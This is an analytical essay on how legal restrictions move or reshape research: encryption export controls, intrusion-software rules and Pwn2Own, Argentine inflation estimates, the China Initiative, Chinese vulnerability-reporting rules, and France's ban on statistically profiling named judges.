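Schneier and colleagues also say the 1999 study of encryption products showed that the controls "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". That goes too far, since we don't know how many products would have been available without the controls. Counting products also gives a Finnish file-encryption program the same weight as a browser that millions of people use. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that the controls had reduced American companies' market share in 14 countries and had little or no effect in seven others.

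The Bureau of Export Administration, which was defending its own policy, argued that export controls could still be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Diffie and Landau opposed the policy, but they also think it prevented the widespread use of encryption for 40 of its 50 years. The number of foreign products could grow while most people abroad kept using American software with weak encryption.

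The 1999 study's best evidence that the controls caused foreign work is a handful of products sold to make up for the weak encryption in American exports. Baltimore Technologies, which had offices in Ireland, Britain and Australia, sold WebSecure, a program that sent traffic from export browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. Few customers would have needed it without the American limit. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks a similar upgrade. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a working group of the presidential advisory subcommittee that Baker later chaired. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of Brokat's revenue, so the controls may have helped it win business in other software too.

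Brokat's growth counts as displacement only if an American company would otherwise have done the work. Hoffman and colleagues also found American companies, including PGP, RSA and Sun, that had bought foreign expertise and left it abroad. But they didn't estimate how many of the 805 products existed because of the controls. They wrote that the expertise already existed in many countries, so the technology was not "slipping away from the United States".

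### Whether academic research moved

The NSA tried to control academic cryptography research in the 1970s. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts how an NSA employee unofficially warned the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, that a conference talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography could break export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor, but later lifted it.

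In 1980 researchers began a voluntary scheme for submitting papers to the NSA before publication. By 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council saw no long-term chilling effects on academic research. The council had no reason to play down the harm, since its report recommended looser controls. But it based this judgment on a 1994 report that Landau had helped write and did not survey researchers, so it could have missed papers that researchers decided against writing.

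Diffie and Landau also think that the government, after failing to control research and publication, turned to controlling the use of encryption. They add that most researchers ignored the export law, unlike Bernstein, who went to court. These researchers did openly, without moving abroad, what the government said was illegal. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), Diffie and Landau write that export controls "even had an impact on research", but they cite only Bernstein's case.

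Some of the best cryptography of the period came from abroad. In 1997 the American government invited designs for a new encryption standard, and ten of the 15 candidates came from outside the United States. Two Belgians designed the winner, Rijndael. This shows that foreign researchers were at least as good as American ones, but it isn't evidence that the controls moved any research, since the Belgians were working in their own country.

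Relocation may have been more likely among people trained in the United States. Hoffman and colleagues noted that the founders of foreign encryption companies had often studied abroad, frequently in America. Until the rules changed in 2000, a foreign national needed an export licence to work on encryption for an American company, even inside the United States. This gave foreign graduates another reason to work elsewhere. Nobody seems to have counted how many did, and many would have gone home anyway.

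Academics probably had less to gain from leaving than companies did. A professor could publish an algorithm on paper for readers around the world, while a company that couldn't sell strong encryption abroad risked losing half its market. The current rules favor openness. Stanford's *Export Controls* (2021, updated 2025) advises researchers to post encryption code on a public website, without a login, as soon as possible to avoid trouble with the export regulations.

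### Intrusion software and the contest in Japan

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", in response to companies that sold spying programs to repressive governments. The definition covers software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defences and then either extract data or make the device run outside instructions. The controls apply to the systems for creating, delivering and commanding such software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

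That last category worried security researchers. To fix a flaw, a manufacturer often needs to know how an attacker would exploit it, but an explanation of how to build a working exploit could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher might therefore need a licence to send that explanation to a company in another country. The United States published a draft of its own rule in May 2015 and agreed to rewrite it after security companies and researchers objected.

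Japan had already put the controls into its own law. The American company HP had been running Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest at the PacSec security conference in Tokyo where researchers won prizes for breaking into phones. HP told the manufacturers how the winners had done it, so information about working exploits routinely crossed borders. In September 2015 HP announced that it would not run that November's contest, because of the complexity of getting export licences in time.

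The agreement alone does not explain the decision, because HP had run a sister contest that March in Canada, which was also a Wassenaar member. Each country wrote its own rules, and HP's lawyers had to assess the risk under each. The conference's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, held a smaller event without HP, where a Chinese researcher broke into an Android phone through its browser.

HP did not move the contest to a country outside the agreement, and the interruption was short. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, bought the HP unit that had run the contest and brought the contest back to Tokyo in 2016. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

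## Whether people or findings cross the border: Argentina, the United States and China

American encryption firms got around the export rules mostly by paying foreigners to write the code, so hardly anyone had to emigrate. Research can also go abroad in other ways. Analysts may leave, as some scientists of Chinese descent left the United States during the Justice Department's China Initiative. People in another country may do the analysis while analysts at home go quiet, which is roughly what happened to inflation estimates in Argentina. Or analysts may stay, keep working and send their findings to foreign readers, which the Chinese government has tried to control for software vulnerabilities.

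Of the three governments, only Argentina's threatened people with jail for publishing an analysis. The American prosecutions concerned undisclosed ties to China, and the Chinese rules work mainly through employers and regulators. The American and Chinese cases are still useful because researchers have measured who left and what findings stopped going abroad, which nobody has done for most laws that make analysis a crime.

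### Argentina's unofficial inflation estimates

In January 2007, after annual inflation had passed 12%, the Argentine government took control of the national statistics institute and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. Economists and private firms began pricing small baskets of goods themselves and got much higher figures than the official ones. The government said their samples were too small to be representative. Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes in *Online and official price indexes* (2013) that in February 2011 the government sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing. He writes that most of them had to comply.

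The letters were about publishing, so economists could comply and keep calculating. Some evidently did, because opposition members of Congress began releasing a monthly average of private estimates. Legislators had immunity, and an average doesn't reveal which firm supplied which number. This was a mild form of concealment, since the public still got a figure but nobody could check the method behind it or ask the economists to defend it.

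Cavallo collected prices online instead. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software visited the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day and recorded the price of every product on sale, an average of 20,752 per retailer. For each category of goods, he took the geometric mean of the day's price changes. If one of two brands of milk goes up by 10% and the other stays the same, for example, the price of milk rises by a factor of √1.10, or about 4.9%. He multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category, then averaged the categories using the weights from the official index.

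In Argentina, online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official figure for the same kinds of goods was 8.38%. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled and the official one grew by 35%. Cavallo used the other four countries to test whether online prices simply behave differently from shop prices. In Chile, the online rate was 3.00% and the official rate was 3.19%. In Venezuela, where inflation was even higher than in Argentina, they were 27.43% and 29.38%. He also tried a second Argentine supermarket, only the goods under price controls, and a copy of the official basket of basic foods, which rose by 91% online and 31% officially. None of these closed the gap. An index built from one third of the online inflation rate followed the official series closely, which suggested to him that officials were altering the final number rather than thousands of prices.

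Cavallo started his index long before the threats, so it does not count as research that they drove abroad. His paper dates his website of alternative price indexes to March 2008, and the project's own history, *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), dates it to 2007. An early version of the paper was part of his doctorate at Harvard. He would have done the work anyway, and the letters only made it more important by silencing economists in Buenos Aires who were doing something similar.

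Cavallo thought the government could not interfere with his data because he collected it remotely. It could not interfere with his software, but it was already making price agreements with the big supermarket chains and might have pressed them to change what their websites showed. It apparently didn't, or at least the prices he collected kept rising.

Cavallo, working in Massachusetts, could replace only some of the missing price data. His index covered supermarket goods, which accounted for 48.51% of the Argentine consumer price index, and used prices only from Buenos Aires. Seven provincial governments that had been publishing regional estimates announced that they would stop. Cavallo links this to their dependence on federal tax money, which is a different kind of pressure from a threat of jail. Being abroad mainly protected him from the fines, since the technique itself did not require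 a foreign base. An Argentine team, Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring inflation in Argentina*, later built price indexes for cities from web data at what they estimated was a thousandth of the usual cost.

### Scientists who left the United States

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in the autumn of 2018 to fight economic espionage, including at universities. It did not make any kind of research a crime. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, found "scant evidence" that the results had justified the cost. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, most of Chinese origin, and focused on affiliations with China rather than on spying. The Justice Department ended the programme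 on 23 February 2022.

An American researcher who feared the anti-circumvention law could switch topics, but that would not have protected a chemist with an old appointment at a Chinese university from the China Initiative, because the risk came from the appointment. If fear of prosecution ever makes researchers emigrate, it should have done so under the Initiative.

The main evidence on departures comes from *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which is based on the institutional affiliations listed on more than 200 million scientific papers. A scientist who lists an American university one year and a Chinese one a few years later has presumably moved. The counts, released as *Data for "Caught in the Crossfire"* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), cover scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States. Departures rose by 75% after 2018, and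 two-thirds of those who moved went to China, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

The 75% increase is measured against the same group's departures before 2018, which is a weak test because Xie and colleagues describe a steady increase in return migration rather than a sudden jump. In an invented example, 100 scientists left in the last year before the initiative, and departures had been growing by 10% a year. If that growth had continued, 133 would have left three years later without the initiative. If 175 left, the initiative explains at most 42 of the 75 extra departures, and China's growing universities and the pandemic could explain some of those. Comparing this group with scientists from India or Europe who also began their careers in the United States would help, since they faced the same pandemic but had less to fear from the prosecutors. Most of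 the scientists in the group stayed, which the percentage doesn't show.

Xie and colleagues also surveyed academics of Chinese descent at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2023), so the programme ended while people were still answering. Of the 1,304 respondents, over a third felt unwelcome in the United States and 72% felt unsafe (*In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'*, 2023), and 86% found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier. According to the Stanford summary, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applications for federal grants. Most scientists born in China intend to stay, also according to the summary, so considering a move seems to have been much more common than planning one.

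Yu Xie and Xihong Lin, who co-wrote the study, chaired the data committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that announced the study in its *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). Worried people were probably also more likely to answer. Neither problem affects the migration counts, which come from papers that scientists published for other reasons.

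The grant figure deserves more attention than it usually gets, because counts of departures miss scientists who stay in the country but stop applying for federal money and do less research, or cheaper research. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* looked for this loss in publications. It studied the effects of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, into grant holders' unreported foreign ties, which lasted six years. After the investigations, scientists who had previously collaborated with China published fewer papers related to the life sciences, and their work had less impact overall.

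This design has an advantage over the migration counts because it has a comparison group. The investigations fell mainly on scientists with Chinese partners. Scientists with partners in other countries lived through the same pandemic and competed for the same grants, so their work can be used to estimate what would have happened without the investigations. The comparison is imperfect because travel to China was harder than travel to most places during the pandemic, which alone would have hurt joint projects.

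The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists at five institutions, nearly all of them senior and about half of Chinese heritage. Most had worked with partners in China or planned to, and they were reluctant to start or continue these projects. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. So some people left, but more seem to have stayed and dropped their Chinese partners. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, has acknowledged that government actions created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

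### Chinese hackers and foreign contests

Pwn2Own, the contest whose Tokyo edition HP cancelled in 2015, pays people to break into popular products. In *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a report for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, Benincasa (2024) calculates that Chinese teams won 13% of the main event's prize money in 2014 and 79% in 2017, when they took all top five places.

That September Zhou Hongyi, the head of Qihoo 360, whose team had won at Pwn2Own, called such successes "imaginary" and argued that the hackers and their knowledge should stay in China. At the end of the year the government told Chaitin Technology, a Beijing firm that had also won money there, not to enter contests abroad, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese teams were absent from Pwn2Own the following March. CyberScoop's *Hackers beat Firefox and Safari to earn $105K at Pwn2Own* (2018) attributed their absence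 to new regulations from Beijing. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (2018), paid out $267,000, less than a third of what it had paid the year before.

| Pwn2Own, main event | Total prizes | Chinese teams | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $557,000 | $235,000 | $322,000 |
| 2016 | $460,000 | $315,000 | $145,000 |
| 2017 | $833,000 | $665,000 | $168,000 |
| 2018 | $267,000 | none | $267,000 |

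Other contestants won about $99,000 more in 2018 than in 2017, only 15% of what the Chinese teams had won. The comparison is rough because the prizes and targets change every year. Benincasa adds that nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel at Pwn2Own in 2022 and 2023, which ended 15 years of attempts on Apple products. He thinks the absence of Chinese specialists explains this better than perfect phone security would.

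Very little of the research stopped. In November 2018 a new contest, the Tianfu Cup, opened in the Chinese city of Chengdu and paid more than $1 million in two days, while the two Pwn2Own events that year paid about $600,000 in total, according to SecurityWeek (2018). Qihoo 360 and Tencent, which had dominated Pwn2Own in Canada, also won in Chengdu. The organisers reported the flaws to the makers, as Pwn2Own does, but others may have learned of them first. Zhao Qixun of Qihoo 360 won $200,000 for an iPhone exploit, and attackers soon used it against Uyghurs, until Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. According to chat logs leaked from i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, a ministry also passed exploits from the 2021 contest to police in Jiangsu province. Benincasa infers that security agencies routinely receive the contest's exploits. The logs support this, but there is no direct evidence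 either way for most of the flaws.

This work has since become harder to follow from outside China. The 2023 contest shifted towards Chinese products and dropped its English website. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Chinese contests now include domestic electric cars, phones and computers, and that Benincasa searches online coverage for signs that anyone publishes the results.

### Reports to foreign companies after the 2021 rules

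China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may publish a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, or publish tools made to exploit flaws. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher may therefore still report a flaw in Windows to Microsoft.

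The one well-known punishment came within months. A researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in millions of systems, and reported it privately to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry promptly. The regulator disciplined the company, and nobody went to prison. Press reports disagree on whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a contract, according to *Dragon Tails*, a study by Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022) for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

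Scott and colleagues examined whether the rules had reduced the supply of Chinese findings. Companies often credit whoever reported a flaw they fix, so the team collected these credits from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 and looked for a change at three dates: July 2020, when the reporting duty first appeared in a draft law; July 2021, when the government published the rules; and September 2021. Credits from Apple and VMware did not change significantly. F5 had never credited a Chinese company, and the big drop at Red Hat came in 2017, before the draft law.

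Microsoft was the exception. Its credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Scott and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the earlier months and projected the Chinese number forward from credits to everyone else. The model predicted about 27 a month, and the actual average was about 11, a shortfall of 61% (95% interval 37% to 86%).

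Scott and colleagues conclude that American sanctions, rather than the Chinese rules, were the main cause of the fall in Chinese credits. Qihoo 360 accounted for 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and 11 of the 230 afterwards, and the US Commerce Department had put the company on a list of foreign firms subject to trade restrictions on 5 June 2020. No other company's credits fell at the same moment. Credits to individuals or to nobody rose by a similar amount at the same time, so Microsoft may have gone on fixing flaws that Qihoo had already reported, without crediting the company. Scott and colleagues call their model a proof of concept, partly because it has one predictor and the software's developers recommend at least five.

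Benincasa's counts run for longer and include more individual researchers.

| Reports from Chinese researchers | Per month, 2017–2020 | Per month, 2021–2023 | Share of all reports, 2017–2020 | Share of all reports, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 | 27% | 18% |
| Google Android | 19 | 19 | 49% | 37% |
| Apple (to January 2022 only) | 6 | 11 | 15% | 28% |

Chinese researchers sent at least as many reports a month as before, and their share at Microsoft and Google fell because other people sent more. Benincasa gives the earlier Android share as 56%, but his counts of 916 Chinese reports and 955 others make it 49%. His second period starts eight months before the rules took effect, and the Apple figures stop about five months after, so the Apple increase is weak evidence of what happened under the rules. The Microsoft and Android figures cover more than two years under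 the rules, so they are better evidence that the reports kept coming.

They also help to explain the slump that Scott and colleagues saw at Microsoft. Yuki Chen, who had written 215 of the 314 reports from Qihoo's best team, left in 2020 and joined Cyber Kunlun, a new Beijing company founded by former Qihoo staff. Kunlun then became Microsoft's largest Chinese source. American sanctions had made Qihoo a bad place to work for anyone reporting flaws to Americans, and its best researcher could avoid that problem by changing employers without leaving China.

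These data therefore do not show that China's rules kept reports at home, but the rules did give the state a copy of them. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a later Atlantic Council study found that the government shares the flaws with state-sponsored hackers, who exploit them. Makers often need weeks or months to fix a flaw, so an agency that learns of one within two days may have plenty of time to use it.

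As in Germany, a count of reports also can't show what researchers withheld. The flaws that matter most may never have gone to a foreign maker, because buyers at home pay well. A Chinese Academy of Sciences platform offers up to $2.8 million for a way to break into Android, while Google's largest reward by 2018 was $112,000. Researchers who sold to the academy's platform or gave up research would not appear in any of these tables.

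### Who could leave, who enforced and who received the work

| | Argentina | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials acted against | Publishing unofficial inflation estimates | Undisclosed ties to China | Entering foreign contests, and not telling the ministry about flaws |
| Who enforced it | The government, by letter to named economists | Federal prosecutors, and the NIH through grants | Ministries, mainly through employers |
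| Who could leave | Few had reason to, since their subject and clients were at home | Scientists whom a foreign university would hire | Employees could change firms more easily than countries |
| Who received the work | The public, through legislators and MIT | Foreign universities, mostly Chinese, from those who left | Chinese contests, the state and foreign makers |

The Argentine economists and the American scientists faced threats of similar size, since both governments could in principle jail people and both pursued only a few. But the American scientists could more easily work abroad. A university in Beijing or Singapore will hire a biologist from Boston and give her a laboratory, while a consultant who sells forecasts to companies in Buenos Aires has no equivalent offer. Emigration by researchers therefore depends as much on the foreign job market as on the law, and it should be most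 common in fields where universities and companies already compete internationally for staff.

Analysis can move abroad without the analyst if the raw material can be obtained there. Cavallo could read Argentine prices from Massachusetts, just as a French customer can post saliva to a foreign laboratory for an ancestry test that is illegal at home. The raw material for finding vulnerabilities is usually even easier to obtain, since anyone can buy an iPhone. This may be why the Chinese government regulated contests and reports instead of the research itself. Stopping people from studying phones would have been nearly impossible, and the government wanted the results.

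The Chinese government also had the easiest enforcement job. Nearly all the contestants worked for a few large companies that depend on its goodwill, so it only had to speak to their employers and needed no trial. American prosecutors needed evidence against each professor that would hold up in court, and some of their cases failed, including the one against Gang Chen of MIT, which they dropped before trial.

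A country where a few people do much of the research can also lose a large share of it when one of them leaves. From 2021 to 2023 Yuki Chen alone wrote 197 of the 783 Chinese reports to Microsoft, a quarter of the total. If he had gone to work in Singapore, the count of people leaving would have risen by only one, but China would have lost a quarter of that research.

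## Research changed in form: France's ban on analysing named judges

China let its researchers study phones but controlled where the results went. France similarly lets anyone download a court ruling, read the judge's name on it and count how often that court finds for tenants or employers. But since 2019 it has been a crime to use the names to study how individual judges decide. A French researcher can obey this law by comparing courts instead of judges, without emigrating or giving up the subject, so the ban is a good test of whether researchers will substitute legal analysis for the banned kind.

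### What Article 33 forbids

Article 33 of a French justice reform act (French Parliament, 2019, *LOI no 2019-222 du 23 mars 2019*) bans reusing the "identity data" of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. Violations carry the same penalties as the older offence of unfairly collecting personal data, up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. A company can be fined five times as much, or 1.5 million euros (Shefet, 2020, *Profiling of judges*).

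The ban covers much more than league tables. Because "effect" is enough, a researcher with no interest in individual judges could break the law if the results let readers compare them. The article also forbids reuse even when nothing is published, so a law firm could commit an offence with a spreadsheet it never shares outside the firm.

Newspapers can still legally name the judge in a case, and researchers can still publish statistics by court, chamber, subject or period. The article does not protect lawyers. In 2020 the legal-data company Doctrine was selling statistics on named lawyers, according to Shefet, and the national bar council had already asked for lawyers to have the same protection as judges.

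### SupraLegem

The ban goes back to a software side project by Michaël Benesty, a tax lawyer at Deloitte, who told the story under his web handle, pommedeterresautee, in *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*. In 2016 he had a tool for finding the rare rulings that went against the tax office, and he used it to test rumours that judges treated immigration cases unevenly. He analysed about 350,000 administrative court rulings that the government had already put online. He found very large differences between judges in how often they upheld orders to leave French territory, and these differences were stable from year to year.

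Benesty and a friend, a Google engineer in New York, published the results on a free website, SupraLegem, which named the judges and linked to the rulings so that visitors could check the calculations. Benesty had sent his slides beforehand to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, but got no reply. He later learned that the court's browser could not open the link. He thinks the court would otherwise have asked him to remove the names, and that the matter might have ended there.

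Within hours of SupraLegem's publication, judges began sending angry emails. Deloitte did not want to be drawn into the argument, and a committee at Google questioned the friend about who owned the code and whether the site could harm the company's reputation. The two men closed the site before any law prohibited it. The research therefore ended under pressure from employers and the legal profession, and its closure cannot be counted as an effect of Article 33.

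The finding of bias was less secure than its supporters suggest. The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, in Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), call the evidence compelling, partly on the grounds that cases were randomly distributed among the judges. But Shefet explains that in France the president of each court allocates cases, usually for the coming year, rather than assigning them by lottery.

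Judges can differ in how often they grant appeals simply because they hear different kinds of cases. Suppose one judge mostly hears appeals from people the police have just detained, and 10% of these deserve to succeed. Another mostly hears appeals from families who have lived in France for years, and 40% deserve to succeed. Even if both decide every case correctly, the second will look four times as generous. Benesty was more careful, writing that the differences might point to a systemic problem if they persisted after controls for the mix of cases. Panels complicate the comparison further, because a presiding judge's record includes rulings on which two colleagues also voted. The 2019 act made it a crime to carry out a better study that dealt with both problems.

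### How the ban became law

In 2016 Parliament had promised to put all court rulings online, and the justice ministry asked a law professor, Loïc Cadiet, to work out how. His task force had 30 members, 20 of them judges. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a second post by Benesty, goes through the minutes of the task force's hearings. Three judges' unions cited SupraLegem as a warning. One of them, which represents administrative judges, feared that the public would label judges as for or against foreigners and that lawyers would demand their removal from cases. A fourth union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed taking names off rulings and said that judges should not hide.

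Cadiet's report warned about profiling but did not propose making it a crime. The governing party added the offence to the reform bill through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No 1425* (2018). The sponsors wanted to prevent rankings that would let people call one judge harsher than another, or more inclined to find for women than for men. The justice minister, Nicole Belloubet, supported the amendment, citing forum shopping, which means choosing the court most likely to rule in one's favour. An opposition member, Sébastien Huyghe, replied that sentences did vary by court and by judge, and that the amendment hid this. Few members attended the debate, and the bill passed its final vote by 31 to 11 in a chamber of 577.

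Belloubet defended Article 33 by warning that people would study how severe each court was and then pick one. The article does not prevent this, because it protects the identities of judges and not those of courts.

Opposition members then took the bill to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect. They argued that better information about judges would put litigants on a more equal footing. On 21 March 2019, the Council upheld the ban in its *Décision n° 2019-778 DC*. It reasoned that Parliament had wanted to stop people from using rulings to profile judges, since profiles could lead to pressure on judges or to strategic choices of court (forum shopping) that would distort the working of justice. Shefet complains that the Council did not examine the forum-shopping argument in any detail.

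### Whether the reasons are good ones

That argument is weak because of how French cases reach a judge. A plaintiff can normally sue only where the defendant lives or, in some disputes, where the goods arrived or the harm occurred. Philippe Glaser, a Paris technology lawyer, added in Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* that nobody can know the exact composition of the bench in advance. If so, a profile of one judge adds little to the statistics on the whole court, which are legal. The argument is stronger for small courts, where a litigant may be able to guess who will sit on a given day, but Shefet thinks a general ban is disproportionate to such an exceptional risk. Assigning cases by lottery, as many American courts do, would address that risk directly.

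French judges' worry that publishing named statistics would push them towards the average is harder to dismiss. A judge who believes the law requires her to allow half of her appeals might allow fewer if a website showed that her colleagues allowed a fifth. This could happen even if litigants could not choose their judge. The objection assumes, though, that the average is a worse guide to the law than the individual judge, and sometimes an outlying judge is wrong about the law.

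Safety comes up most often in the recent debate. Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest judges' union, told a government working group that most of the dangers it had predicted in 2018 had come true. One of its members was collecting her son from school when another parent demanded that she justify an acquittal, though the parent knew of her from the press. The working group heard more than 60 people and reported in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025) that it had found only one confirmed case of a threat or confrontation resulting directly from the online rulings. In that case, a judge on holiday was made to explain decisions that other holidaymakers had found online. Most threats come earlier, around the time of the trial. A ban on statistics does little to prevent any of this, because an angry litigant needs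 only the name on a single ruling.

Langford and Madsen accept that protecting the courts from unfounded attacks can justify some limits on speech, but they object to the breadth of this one. The European Court of Human Rights requires such limits to be clear and no wider than necessary, while Article 33 has no exception for scholarship and carries a possible prison sentence. They argue that it could cover ordinary legal writing that links a doctrine to the judges who developed it, as American lawyers do when they speak of the "Warren Court". Lawyers also need to study judges because a party who asks a judge to step aside for bias must usually show something about how that judge has behaved. The bar that represents clients before the highest courts raised this point with the working group.

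### How the companies adapted

The fullest evidence on what happened next comes from Stern (2025), in *Data Politics*. Rachel Stern, a law professor at Berkeley, interviewed 25 judges, lawyers, academics, legal publishers and data scientists who had taken part in the debate, in the year from August 2022. Several start-ups had built their publicity around "predictive justice", software that estimates the likely result of a case from past rulings. When the ban passed, a co-founder of one of them, Predictice, called laws like it "a disgrace for a democracy".

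By the time of Stern's interviews, the tone had changed. Someone at a start-up told her that the company was not very interested in statistics because "it's just not the French way", and that its job now was to calm people down and offer services that respected French traditions and fears. Even some supporters of open data had come to think limits on studying judges' records were reasonable.

The Ministère de la Justice report supports this account, concluding that the offence had an effect because legal publishers and technology companies refrained from profiling judges. No company appears to have closed or moved abroad because of the ban. They still sell search tools and analysis of rulings, so their main response was to substitute other products for profiling.

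It is less certain that the threat of prison caused the change. Predictice had tested its software in courts in Douai and Rennes in 2017, and the courts called the trial a failure and ended it two years before the ban. Start-ups also depended on the courts for rulings and wanted to sell to lawyers, many of whom feared that software would replace them. That gave them good commercial reasons not to publish rankings of judges. The start-up's remark about the French way also fits Penney's view that people who are unsure what the law allows conform to what others find acceptable.

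For much of the period, an outsider would also have struggled to profile most French judges even if it had been legal, because the rulings were hard to get or use. Rulings of the lower civil courts began to go online only in December 2023, almost five years after the ban, and the government planned to add criminal rulings by the end of 2026. The administrative courts, which Benesty had studied, released their lower-court rulings as bulk files with no search engine, and some of Stern's interviewees believed the courts had made the files hard to use on purpose. Doctrine was an exception, since it was advertising nine million rulings by 2019.

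### What statistics by court leave out

A company selling legal research loses little by leaving out judges' names. Benesty told Cadiet's task force that the names did not improve his software, which was meant to find useful precedents. But his original question was whether the result of an appeal depends on which judge hears it, and no statistic for a whole court or chamber can answer that. In this invented example, four judges each hear 100 appeals against deportation.

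| Chamber | Judge | Appeals allowed | Chamber's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 | |
| First | B | 50 | 30% |
| Second | C | 30 | |
| Second | D | 30 | 30% |

The statistics the law allows show no difference between the two chambers. But in the first chamber, an appellant is five times as likely to win before Judge B as before Judge A. If the two judges hear similar cases, that is the kind of unfairness Benesty was looking for.

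A scholar might try to get round this by replacing names with letters, as the table does. But calculating the rates still requires sorting real rulings by judge, and on a literal reading that step already reuses identity data to compare judges. The same would be true of a study that published only the average gap between colleagues. On the other hand, the sponsors were worried about rankings, and nobody can rank named judges from a table of anonymous letters. Langford and Madsen ask how far researchers must go in anonymising judges to be safe. France has no ruling comparable to the 2009 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court explained which hacking tools its criminal law covered, and no prosecution under Article 33 is publicly known.

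With no cases to go by, a cautious university lawyer would probably advise against studying individual judges in any form. It is difficult to show that this has happened, because there were very few such studies either before or after 2019. French courts publish no dissenting opinions, so scholars cannot count individual votes as they do for American judges. SupraLegem was the prominent early attempt to get round this problem. French sociologists have written at length about the dispute itself and about how courts prepare rulings for release, which requires no statistics on judges. Stern also notes an important lack of grassroots research on whether French lawyers use the available rulings to choose courts or advise clients. The ban probably prevented follow-up studies to Benesty's, but the evidence is the absence of such studies since 2016, which began before the ban.

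### Whether profiling went underground

Some people expected the analysis to continue in secret. Stern quotes a data scientist at the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, who said in 2019 that nobody would sell profiles any more but law firms would make them "under the radar". Legal Futures quoted sceptics who expected litigants to keep receiving confidential advice about judges' habits.

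These were predictions, and neither source reports a firm doing it. In 2025 the Union syndicale des magistrats told the working group that the online rulings made it possible to build statistical models of named judges despite the offence, and to spread the results freely. It gave examples of judges whom strangers had recognised or confronted, but none of profiles in circulation. The working group agreed that anyone, including foreign operators, could now easily profile judges on the internet, and that there was no real check on whether people obeyed the ban.

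Hidden profiling is nevertheless plausible, since a litigation department could do it with a few hundred downloaded rulings and a spreadsheet. An outsider could not tell the results from the experience of a lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for 20 years. If it happens, it favours clients who can afford a large firm, whereas a free public website would have given everyone the same figures. Opposition members made a similar point about equality between litigants before the Constitutional Council.

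### A foreign academic who names French judges

Langford and Madsen, who work in Scandinavia, asked whether the police would arrest them on arrival in France for their research on French judges in international courts. The risk from that research seems small. The amendment's sponsors described a ban on reusing data from the open-data programme, which does not include judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and the Constitutional Council referred to names in rulings that French courts publish online.

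A harder case would be a political scientist in Oslo who downloads 20,000 French deportation rulings and publishes the success rates of 80 named judges. She would have done what Article 33 forbids, but in Norway, where it is not a crime. French criminal law treats an online offence against someone living in France as committed there, so a French prosecutor could claim jurisdiction. Shefet also thinks the article's wording leaves room to prosecute people who use foreign profiles in France, perhaps under the rules on handling stolen goods. A French lawyer who quoted the political scientist's table in court might then be at greater risk than she would.

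Norway would be unlikely to hand her over, since countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places. She would be at risk if she travelled to France for a conference, and a specialist in French courts would find such visits hard to avoid. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, withheld his results because he regularly visited the United States and faced a similar risk there. She would also find it hard to recruit a French co-author, who would face the full penalty at home. Without one, she might misread how a court allocates its cases, which is the point on which the SupraLegem figures were open to doubt.

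Websites based elsewhere in the European Union have some further protection, because EU rules on online services normally subject a provider to the law of the country where it is based. Before acting against a site in another member state, France would have to notify the European Commission and ask that state to intervene. As of April 2020, Shefet had found no sign that France had done either.

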